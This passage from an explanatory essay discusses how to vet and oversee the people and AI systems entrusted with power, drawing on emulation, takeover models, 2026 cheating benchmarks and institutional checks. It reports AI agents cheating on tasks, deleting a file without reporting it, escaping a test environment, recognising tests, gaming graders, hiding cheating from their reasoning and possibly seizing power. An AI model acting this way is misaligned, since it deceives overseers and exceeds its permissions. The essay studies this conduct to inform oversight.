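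Consent might seem to help more in Shulman's version than in Emma's. Emma could not agree to anything before her makers began working on her, because she did not exist, whereas an ordinary candidate could agree to the tests before the scan. Some people might not regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. On that view, deleting a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening.

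But a copy that is about to be deleted might change its mind, and telling it enough to renew its consent would spoil the test. Asking for volunteers also selects for unusual people, those willing to have thousands of their copies deceived and deleted. Examiners might wonder whether someone so relaxed about their own copies would be as relaxed about other people's lives.

Emulations might not be conscious, but Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, deleting 3,000 copies would be as bad in expectation as killing 30 people, if destroying a copy with such interests is as bad as killing a person. Someone who expects the vetting to prevent a catastrophe might accept that harm. Bradley and Saad answer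 that people have justified many atrocities by appealing to the greater good, so the case for deleting the copies would have to be extremely strong.

### How close is an emulated human?

Scientists are still a long way from emulating a human brain. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map yet, a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. It covers about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

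A wiring diagram is also only part of what an emulation needs. Mineault explains that it records how many connections join two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, or the neurons' electrical properties. Flies are a relatively easy case because their brains are wired much alike, whereas someone vetting a person needs the details that make that person different from everyone else.

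Learning may be the hardest part to copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) points out that most current brain models have fixed connections, so they can't form memories. Such an emulation would not drift, but it might behave plausibly for only a few minutes. If engineers added learning and got its rules slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after years on a drug, recognisable but with a different personality. Examiners then couldn't rely on the original person's good record, and would have to judge the emulation as somebody new.

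A lifelike manner would not prove that an emulation was an accurate copy. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a separate network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, even though a worm's nervous system does not control legs. Similarly, engineers might train an emulation to sound just like a candidate to the candidate's friends, and it might still make different choices from the candidate when it mattered.

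The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports estimates of three to eight years for complete emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and probably a few decades for a human. AI could shorten that, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that even a superintelligent AI would probably need more than a year, because somebody still has to prepare, slice and scan real tissue. Emulated overseers are therefore unlikely to be ready in time to control the first extremely powerful AI systems.

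Testing them would also take a lot of computing power. The same analysis estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, chips common in AI data centres. At 20,000 each, running 3,000 test copies at once would take 60 million H100s. That is more than the analysis's projected world supply at the end of 2026, which is equivalent to about 40 million. A single copy could take the tests one after another, but if each test lasted a day, 3,000 tests would take more than eight years.

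### Language models that imitate people

People can already prompt a large language model to answer questions as a particular person would, but the result isn't an emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the example of a model trained on someone's diary, which might reproduce their style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't. The model would probably also fail in new kinds of situations, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain.

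A vetting officer could use an imitation to suggest questions for the real candidate, but not to run Shulman's tests. Those tests are meant to reveal what someone would do in situations they have never faced, which is where an imitation is least reliable. If a candidate hides an ambition from an interviewer, an imitation based on that interview will lack it too, and may refuse every bribe because the candidate claimed they would.

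## Is choosing a trustworthy person easier than aligning an AI?

A society that worries about human overseers could give some of their authority to an AI system instead. It would then have to align the AI, which may be harder or easier than finding a trustworthy person. An emulated person would be an intermediate case, with a human mind that could be copied and recorded like software.

| | A person | An AI model |
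|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of such minds | Thousands of years of experience | A few years, with frequent new designs |
| Control over how the mind formed | Almost none | A lot, though training has side effects |
| Repeated tests | Few, and the person remembers them | Thousands, on identical copies |
| Access to inner workings | Brain scans and other rough measurements | Complete, but hard to interpret |
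| Response to punishment | Prison and disgrace deter many people | Warnings reduce cheating but do not end it |
| Harm if the judgement is wrong | Limited by one body and the need for helpers | Every copy can have the same flaw |

One argument that people are easier is that an examiner already knows a lot about a candidate before meeting them. Nearly everyone wants affection and respect, fears pain and gets tired. Most people also have friends and relatives who would suffer if society collapsed. Past experience also gives some idea of how often people betray trust. For example, known spies are extremely rare among Americans with security clearances, and no AI model has a comparable record over several decades.

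A human overseer works slowly, sleeps and eventually dies, so other people have time to notice an abuse and resist it. But these limits matter less if the overseer controls a powerful AI, which could work all night, take over the work of disobedient officials and perhaps extend the overseer's life.

One argument that aligning an AI is easier is that a developer can decide what to reward in training, whereas a government has to choose among adults whose characters formed long ago. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes OpenAI research in which training on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with one small open model, but got much weaker results with others.

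Training can also strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to show how this happens. Suppose a model cuts corners in 10% of its attempts at a task, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while honest attempts succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training scaled the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds of cutting corners would rise by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 20 rounds, the model would cut corners in about 81% of its attempts, even though the developer meant to reward only success.

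Developers can log everything an AI does and run the same test on many copies. A language model's output is usually partly random, so repeating an identical test can produce a different result. Repetition is therefore more informative than it would be with a deterministic emulation. The tests still cover only situations the examiners thought of.

Developers can also read every number inside a model, though they often can't tell what the numbers mean. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises an argument by Nick Cammarata, of the AI research company Goodfire, that most of a network's artificial neurons are understandable. In one open model, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function. Africa calls the most optimistic conclusions highly speculative. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also far from knowing what a model will do with power.

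Punishment is harder to compare between people and AIs. Prison deters people partly because they care about their future, and nobody knows whether an AI has anything similar to lose. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how 22 models responded to warnings on cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, they cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But the warnings made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own software.

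Overall, an AI is easier to examine than a person but harder to understand. Which difference matters more depends partly on how well examiners can infer motives from what they observe.

### The same behaviour fits many motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants. They describe an agent with two parts. A reward function, R, represents its preferences by giving each possible action in each situation a score. A planner, p, turns those preferences into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The agent's complete pattern of behaviour, π, is therefore

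π = p(R).

An observer sees an agent's behaviour and wants to work out its preferences. The behaviour also depends on the agent's planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. The simplest example is a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the agent wants.

Suppose an official refuses a bribe. The obvious explanation is that she wants to be honest and acts sensibly. Everything she does would look the same if she wanted to be corrupt but always did the opposite of what would achieve her aims, or if she had no preferences and just happened to behave this way.

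Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing someone who is the exact opposite of honest and sensible takes barely more code than describing someone who is honest and sensible, because the program only has to reverse the preferences and the planner. Describing someone with no preferences probably takes less code than either. A realistic account of a person takes more, because it has to include many details about human biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate.

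People manage to judge each other because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation alone. For example, they might assume that people usually try to get what they want and are reasonably good at it. Such assumptions are probably more reliable when the judge and the candidate are both human. A person who keeps apologising for a mistake often regrets it, but a language model might apologise because people do so in the text it learned from.

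The result is less damaging to vetting than it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the agent would behave in every situation. A vetting officer who knew that could predict every betrayal without knowing the motives behind it. Real officers see only a small part of someone's behaviour and use motives to guess the rest, so they depend on assumptions that more observation of the same kind may never test. The proof also covers only behaviour. Examining a brain or a neural network might help, but someone would still have to decide which parts represent preferences and which represent mistakes.

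### Human values may fail in unfamiliar conditions

AI systems often make mistakes in situations unlike their training. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that human values probably have the same weakness. *Human safety problem*, a page on an AI safety wiki, quotes a passage that compares a person to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

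Dai thinks that even an obedient and well-meaning AI could push people outside that range. It might give them power faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or invent entertainment they couldn't resist. While trying to help someone work out their values, it might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument. An overseer could then make terrible decisions without becoming greedy, taking a bribe or noticing any change in their character.

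Deliberate manipulation could be worse. Someone training an AI to change people's values can easily check whether the targets now hold the intended view. Training an AI to protect people is harder, because that AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest disagreement.

One objection is that people can notice when a situation is strange and stop to think. Human reasoning has also worked in modern cities and laboratories, which are very different from the conditions humans evolved in. Dai accepts that intuition and careful reasoning can correct each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction. Cults and totalitarian movements have exploited this without AI.

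If human values are the standard for judging success, it is also unclear what it means for them to fail. Dai answers that they may make sense only in a limited range of situations and produce almost random answers elsewhere. We have little direct evidence of how wide that range is, but the argument weakens one of the main advantages of choosing a person, which is our long experience of human beings. That experience includes nobody who controlled an AI far more capable than themselves. Dai has also suggested that building AIs that are safe from the start could be an opportunity to move power away from humans, who are probably unsafe.

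### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Tom Davidson (2025) argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. AI developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI in training much more closely than parents can monitor a child.

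Davidson compares the kinds of people and AIs that would seize power, because a random person or a random AI is unlikely to do so. A person who took over the world would be more likely than most to have dark traits, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI that took over would be at least partly misaligned.

A simple model shows why this step matters. Suppose that values follow a bell curve, with higher scores for better values. Human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI values have a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because people know much less about what future AIs will want. Only minds that score below −2 seize power. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a cutoff c is

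μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. For humans, z is −2, so the average seizer scores

0 − 1 × 0.054 / 0.0228 ≈ −2.4.

For AIs, z is −1, so the average seizer scores

1 − 3 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ −3.6.

The average AI is better than the average person, but the average AI that seizes power is considerably worse than the average person who does. AIs would also seize power more often given the chance, in about 16% of cases compared with 2.3% for people. AIs that seize power are worse on average only if AI values are uncertain enough, with a standard deviation above about 1.2. If the standard deviation were 1, as it is for people, the average AI that seizes power would score about −2.3, slightly better than the average person who does.

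Davidson doubts this model, because bad values may not be the main reason for seizing power. An AI with good aims might seize power to achieve them if it had no strong objection to breaking laws or overriding people. A takeover would then mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible (willing to accept human correction), though they might still have given it fairly good values.

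The model can include this possibility by treating willingness to seize power as a separate trait. Suppose 2.3% of people and 16% of AIs still seize power, but the correlation between this willingness and bad values varies. The table shows the average values of those who seize power.

| Correlation with bad values | Average human seizer | Average AI seizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
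| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the correlation is the same for people and AIs, the AI takeover is better on average whenever that correlation is below about 0.45. Davidson thinks a human takeover would select strongly for dark traits, which suggests the correlation is higher for people and makes the AI takeover look better still. But nobody has measured the correlation for people or for AIs, or the spread of future AIs' values, so we can't tell from the model which takeover would be worse.

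Davidson gives other reasons for leaning towards AI. An AI able to seize power would probably be very competent, and so less likely than a human to make a disastrous mistake, although a human ruler could follow an AI's advice. Davidson also expects AIs to care about things people understand, such as happiness and friendship, because human concepts describe real features of the world that an AI would learn too.

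### What Davidson's critics say

Readers of the online forum LessWrong raised some of the strongest objections in comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. The user evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because an AI would then be more likely to take over and would also be likely to have worse values when it did. Evhub expected developers to rely more on rewarding results, such as code that passes its tests, which would make alignment harder. Davidson accepts that this kind of training could produce AIs that care about efficiency and finishing tasks, and so might fill the future with things people would find worthless.

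Another critic noted that AI systems often learn goals different from the ones their trainers intended, and saw no reason to expect those goals to be familiar to people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this as a serious worry, but a less alarming one for AIs of intermediate ability, because developers don't have to build systems that pursue long-term goals of their own.

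Human extinction might be more likely if an AI took power than if a person did. Almost no competent person wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with unfamiliar goals might kill people because they were in its way. One commenter replied that we have little evidence about what people would do with that much power. Past dictators needed soldiers, workers and admirers, but a dictator with advanced AI might be able to replace them all. A critic answered that even a terrible dictatorship leaves some chance of recovery, while extinction is permanent. That seems a good reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human one, unless the dictatorship could also make itself permanent.

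Several people also disagreed about whether an AI's good behaviour shows good values. An AI that understood its training could behave well until it had enough power to stop behaving well, as a patient human schemer could. One commenter thought that an AI that plays a kind role in every relevant situation is, for practical purposes, kind. But no one has seen how it acts just after taking over the world, so this resembles the dispute about whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like.

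### Are current models nicer than people?

Davidson described the AIs of early 2025 as "really nice and ethical". Test results in 2026 were more mixed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks for users) cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

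| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In the Danish dice game described earlier, students cheated between 36% and 46% of the time, depending on their career plans. The best models look more honest than the students and the worst look less honest, but the students were cheating for money, while the agents were trying to complete a task. The differences between models are more informative, and suggest that nobody should trust or distrust AI in general, just as nobody should trust every job applicant.

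Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a concern that the petty cheating in Gray Swan's results could also be a warning of something worse. The research on schoolchildren found that dishonesty in one situation was a poor guide to dishonesty in another, but AI models may be more consistent. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

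Other tests found cheating even in models from companies that did well in Gray Swan's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with rules about what they could do. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of their 475 runs each, and one Anthropic model cheated in 9.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. The two sets of figures do not conflict, because AISI tested older models than the best ones in Gray Swan's ranking and used different tasks.

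Good behaviour can also have a worrying cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training did what their developers intended or only what they expected their grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

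| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader much more closely. It resembles an employee who behaves well only while the boss rewards good behaviour. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect also may not be universal, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

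Researchers are beginning to study why such tendencies spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Knowing the cause of a bad trait should make it easier to prevent. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified model to suggest that more varied training makes an AI more likely to start reasoning about what will earn it a reward. Variety could therefore make an AI's good behaviour less general, though developers might expect the reverse.

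A developer that finds such a problem can train another version, which no government can do with a human candidate. But as with emulations, a company that keeps training new versions may eventually get a misaligned one past an imperfect test. Outside tests with secret questions, such as Gray Swan's, reduce this risk because the company cannot train a model specifically to pass them.

### Do AI models recognise tests?

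A human candidate knows that an interview is a test, and an AI may also work out that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a trap. One model, GPT-5.5, concluded that it was being tested and gave the user's preferred answer. An examiner who saw only the answer might have thought that the model cared about the user.

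Models sometimes guess wrong about what a test measures. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to outwit an Apollo Research test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In about 70% of these attempts, it was completely wrong about which behaviour the test was measuring. That is reassuring for now, but more capable models will probably make this mistake less often.

Asking a model about its behaviour has some of the same problems as interviewing a person. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, and that they called it wrong less than half the time. Developers can often read the reasoning a model writes as it works, which is a large advantage over a human interview. But models often cheated without mentioning it in this reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

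Examiners can test an AI with a method they couldn't easily use on a person. Højmark and colleagues trained false beliefs into the models, so that nothing in the task itself revealed them. An examiner can't make a future minister sincerely believe that corruption is rewarded and then watch what she does, at least without an elaborate deception. But the method depends on how well training plants the belief, and a capable model might still notice that the task was artificial.

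AI can also do some of the examining. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained one model to question others and look for hidden bad behaviour. In early attempts, the auditor invented alarming findings because these earned it a reward. A better reward fixed much of the problem, and the small auditor then matched a much stronger model. But Rosu and Wang also cite research showing that existing automated auditors largely fail against models trained to resist them, which are the models most like a careful human liar.

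### People choose what an AI is aligned to

Aligning an AI still requires trustworthy people, because somebody has to decide what to reward in training, which tests the AI must pass and whose orders it should follow. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that human and AI takeovers are not entirely distinct, since a human ruler would depend on AI for information and action, and an AI ruler would begin as the product of a human organisation.

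Suppose there is a 2% chance that the people in charge would abuse their power and, independently, a 5% chance that their AI is misaligned. If the AI obeys every order when aligned, and nobody can stop it when misaligned, either failure is enough for disaster. The total risk is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 6.9%.

If an aligned AI refuses abusive orders, and trustworthy people can stop a misaligned AI, then disaster requires both untrustworthy people and a misaligned AI, and the risk falls to 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. But people who meant to abuse their power could train the AI to help them. If they always succeeded, the risk would return to 2%, however good the technical work was.

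Even trustworthy people would have to decide which values to give an AI. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that developers cannot solve the alignment problem without considering whether evolution has made some human values unreliable. For example, people may favour their own group because this helped their ancestors survive, not because their group matters more. A sincere overseer with this bias could pass every test of character and still build the bias into an AI that millions of people rely on.

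## How should AI oversight work if no overseer can be fully trusted?

Much like people who appoint overseers, people who write constitutions have to give power to office-holders whose motives they cannot check, many of whom are not yet born. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume defended the old maxim that whoever designs a government should suppose every man to be a knave with no aim except his own interest. On this view, people who rely only on their rulers' goodwill have "no security at all."

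Hume did not think most people are knaves, and he admitted it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics but false in fact. He explained this partly by arguing that people behave worse in groups. Someone acting alone worries about their honour, but a member of a party can count on its approval for almost anything that helps it.

James Madison applied similar reasoning to the new American government in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788). He expected elections to be the main control on officials, but he also wanted each branch to have the legal means to resist the others, and its members to have personal motives for doing so. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who guards the Senate's powers out of vanity still restrains the president. The arrangement can therefore work even if vetting has failed, as long as the officials' ambitions conflict. It works much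 less well when the senator owes their career to the president.

### Does distrust make people worse?

The economist Bruno Frey objects in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* that rules written for knaves can weaken everyone else's good motives. An official who used to take care out of a sense of duty may stop bothering once every decision needs a countersignature. Economists call this crowding out. Frey still wants rules strict enough to deter exploitation, but thinks a constitution should also convey trust in citizens and politicians.

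The best-known evidence comes from Haifa, Israel, where the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had probably felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them treat the delay as a service they could buy.

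In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet and Frey found that people honoured contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. With weak enforcement, people are careful about whom they deal with, which rewards trustworthiness. With moderate enforcement, they are less careful, but the penalties are still too small to stop cheating. This is a warning against half-hearted oversight, such as an audit that reassures the public but seldom catches anyone. In a survey of the research, Frey concluded that crowding effects also appear outside the laboratory and can outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive.

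These results matter less when one betrayal could be catastrophic. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) acknowledge that people defend strict constitutions partly because bad conduct does disproportionate harm, which makes it reasonable to plan for the worst case even if the average official is decent. Making 98 honest overseers slightly less enthusiastic may be acceptable if it stops two corrupt ones. *In defense of knavish constitutions* argues that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that constraints cultivate virtue better than having none.

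Frey's objection is more useful as a guide to designing checks than as a reason to leave them out. Requiring a second signature from everyone, including the head of the organisation, doesn't single anyone out, so it is much less insulting than imposing extra checks on one official.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret their output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's answer. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent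 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires them to check whether the overseers are honest or have a reason to ignore problems.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry group, the high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028.

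The legal scholar Ben Green had already doubted that such rules would work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot do what the policies expect of them. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green also thought the policies do harm, because a government can use a human overseer to justify a faulty algorithm and then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

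Most of Green's evidence concerns officials who get an algorithm's advice on individual cases, such as a judge looking at a defendant's risk score. Someone whose only job is to stop a system in an emergency has a simpler task but much less practice.

Johann Laux, who also studies AI law, focuses more on how to handle fallible overseers. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he points out that overseers may have bad incentives as well as too little competence, and that the AI Act deals mostly with competence. He proposes borrowing from democracies, which build distrust into their institutions. Officials serve limited terms, make important decisions together, give reasons, and answer to courts and the public. An honest official has little reason to resent this, since the distrust applies to the office rather than the person holding it.

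### Inattention and bad motives

An overseer may approve a harmful action because they missed the danger or because they wanted the harm. The two failures can leave identical records, but they need different remedies.

Attention is especially hard to maintain when problems are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. When half of the images contained the object, people missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. An overseer who has approved 5,000 harmless actions in a row is in a similar position.

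Shorter shifts and fewer trivial requests can help overseers stay alert, and planting fake dangerous requests can test whether they are paying attention. But a corrupt overseer might catch every planted request and still approve a real one because a friend asked. Better training could even make that overseer more dangerous, because they would know which requests matter.

Adding a second reviewer can also backfire if it makes both reviewers less attentive. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of dangerous requests. If two reviewers are each that careful and make independent mistakes, only 1% will get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is checking too, and so misses 35%, about 12% will get past both, which is worse than having one reviewer.

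A corrupt official can also use inattention as a convenient excuse. A single bad approval rarely shows whether the official was careless or corrupt, so investigators need to look at many decisions. Careless approvals should be spread fairly evenly, whereas corrupt ones will tend to help the same people.

### What each safeguard does and costs

Two-person approval protects against someone who would abuse their power alone, or who acts on impulse. It takes more time and requires a second salary, and it fails if the two people collude. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested this in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One person rolled a die in private and reported the number, then a partner did the same, and both won money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported matches about 82% of the time. They cheated less when one partner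 had less to gain from it. The second approver should therefore have nothing to gain from the decision, and ideally should not owe their job to the first.

Separating duties prevents one person from both doing wrong and hiding it. Nick Leeson, a trader for Barings Bank in Singapore, also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades, which helped him hide enormous losses until the bank collapsed in 1995. For a powerful AI system, one person might request an action, another approve it and a third keep the records. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does not fully separate duties, because a company that objects to a shutdown order must first request reconsideration from the Secretary who issued it. Separating duties slows work down, though, and may leave nobody who understands the whole process.

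Rotation and term limits deal with people who change in office and with relationships that turn corrupt over time, but they do little about someone who intended to abuse the office from the start. In a laboratory bribery game, the economist Klaus Abbink found that pairing officials with a new briber each round cut bribes by almost half and the bad decisions that resulted from them by two-thirds. Pairs who kept meeting could build up the trust that a briber needs. Rotation also loses experience, and that loss may be severe in a field where the technology changes every few months. Officials in their last term may also behave worse, as the Brazilian mayors who could not run again did.

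Random assignment stops people from choosing a friendly reviewer. The organisation still vets its reviewers and leaves only the allocation of cases to chance, unlike when an office is filled by lot. In a larger pool, any one bribed reviewer is less likely to get a particular case, but the pool is more likely to contain a corrupt reviewer. If each of 50 reviewers has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 64%. All 50 may also need access to secrets, and a case that needs a specialist may go to a reviewer without the right expertise.

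Audits by outsiders can catch wrongdoing that everyone inside an organisation tolerates. They work best when the organisation does not choose or pay the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that checked their pollution, and these firms often reported falsely that a factory met the legal standard. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to make such a false report, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. An AI company that selects its own evaluators and decides what they can see resembles the factories under the old system.

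Opening a company to auditors gives more people the chance to steal its secrets. Most audits also take place after the decision they review. That is enough to deter an official who makes hundreds of small decisions, but not enough to guard against a single decision that nobody can undo.

Protected whistleblowing matters most when the other safeguards have failed through collusion among the people running them, because it needs only one honest person who knows what is happening. If 20 people know about an abuse and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 88%. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of any report falls to about 33%.

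Employment contracts, like threats, can keep people from reporting risks. In 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News, US senators asked OpenAI about staff agreements that may have discouraged people from reporting risks to regulators. In 2025 California passed a law that forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. The law protects reports to the authorities and to colleagues with the power to deal with the problem, but not conversations with independent researchers.

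Protecting whistleblowers also has drawbacks. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes time. A spy could pose as a whistleblower, and a sincere whistleblower could reveal more than the public needs to know. A confidential channel to an independent body reduces these risks, but it only works if employees believe the body will act.

### Three approvers

Suppose that a dangerous order needs the approval of three people, and that each has a 2% chance of being corrupt. If their corruption is independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is

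0.02³ = 0.000008,

or 8 in a million. That would comfortably meet the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of a high office, using people who are each 20 times too risky to hold it alone.

Independence is a strong assumption. The same president may have appointed all three, the same company may have bribed them, or they may belong to the same political movement. Suppose that a tenth of each person's risk comes from a common cause that corrupts all three together. This cause has a probability of 0.2%, and each person has a further 1.8% chance of being corrupt for separate reasons. The chance that all three are corrupt is then

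0.002 + 0.998 × 0.018³ ≈ 0.002,

or about 2 in 1,000. That is ten times safer than a single approver, but about 250 times more dangerous than the first calculation suggested. Adding seven more approvers would hardly help, because the common cause would corrupt them too. To get below 0.1%, the common cause would have to account for less than a twentieth of each person's risk. Choosing approvers with different employers, backgrounds and patrons would therefore achieve more than choosing a larger number of similar people.

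Requiring unanimity also gives each approver a veto. With independent risks, the chance that at least one of the three is corrupt, and so can block a sound decision, is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

compared with 2% for a single approver. Other voting rules trade one danger against the other. The table includes the common cause, which slightly lowers the chance that at least one approver is corrupt.

| Approvals needed | Corrupt approvers can pass a bad order | Corrupt approvers can block a sound order |
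|---|---|---|
| The only approver | 2% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Any two of three | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.2% | 5.5% |

Requiring two approvals out of three seems best when a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal would be equally bad, which is rare. If an AI system asks for access to a power grid, a wrongful refusal causes delay but a wrongful approval may cause a disaster, so all three people should have to agree. For an emergency shutdown, a wrongful refusal is the worse mistake. Letting any one of three officials order the shutdown would greatly reduce the chance that corruption prevents a necessary one, but it would also make it easier for a corrupt official to shut down a favoured company's competitor. That risk may be tolerable if a court can quickly restart a system that was wrongly shut down.

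These figures probably overstate the danger of collusion, since three corrupt people may want different things. They also leave out honest approvers who make mistakes or give in to threats. A false report that misled all three would be another common cause of failure.

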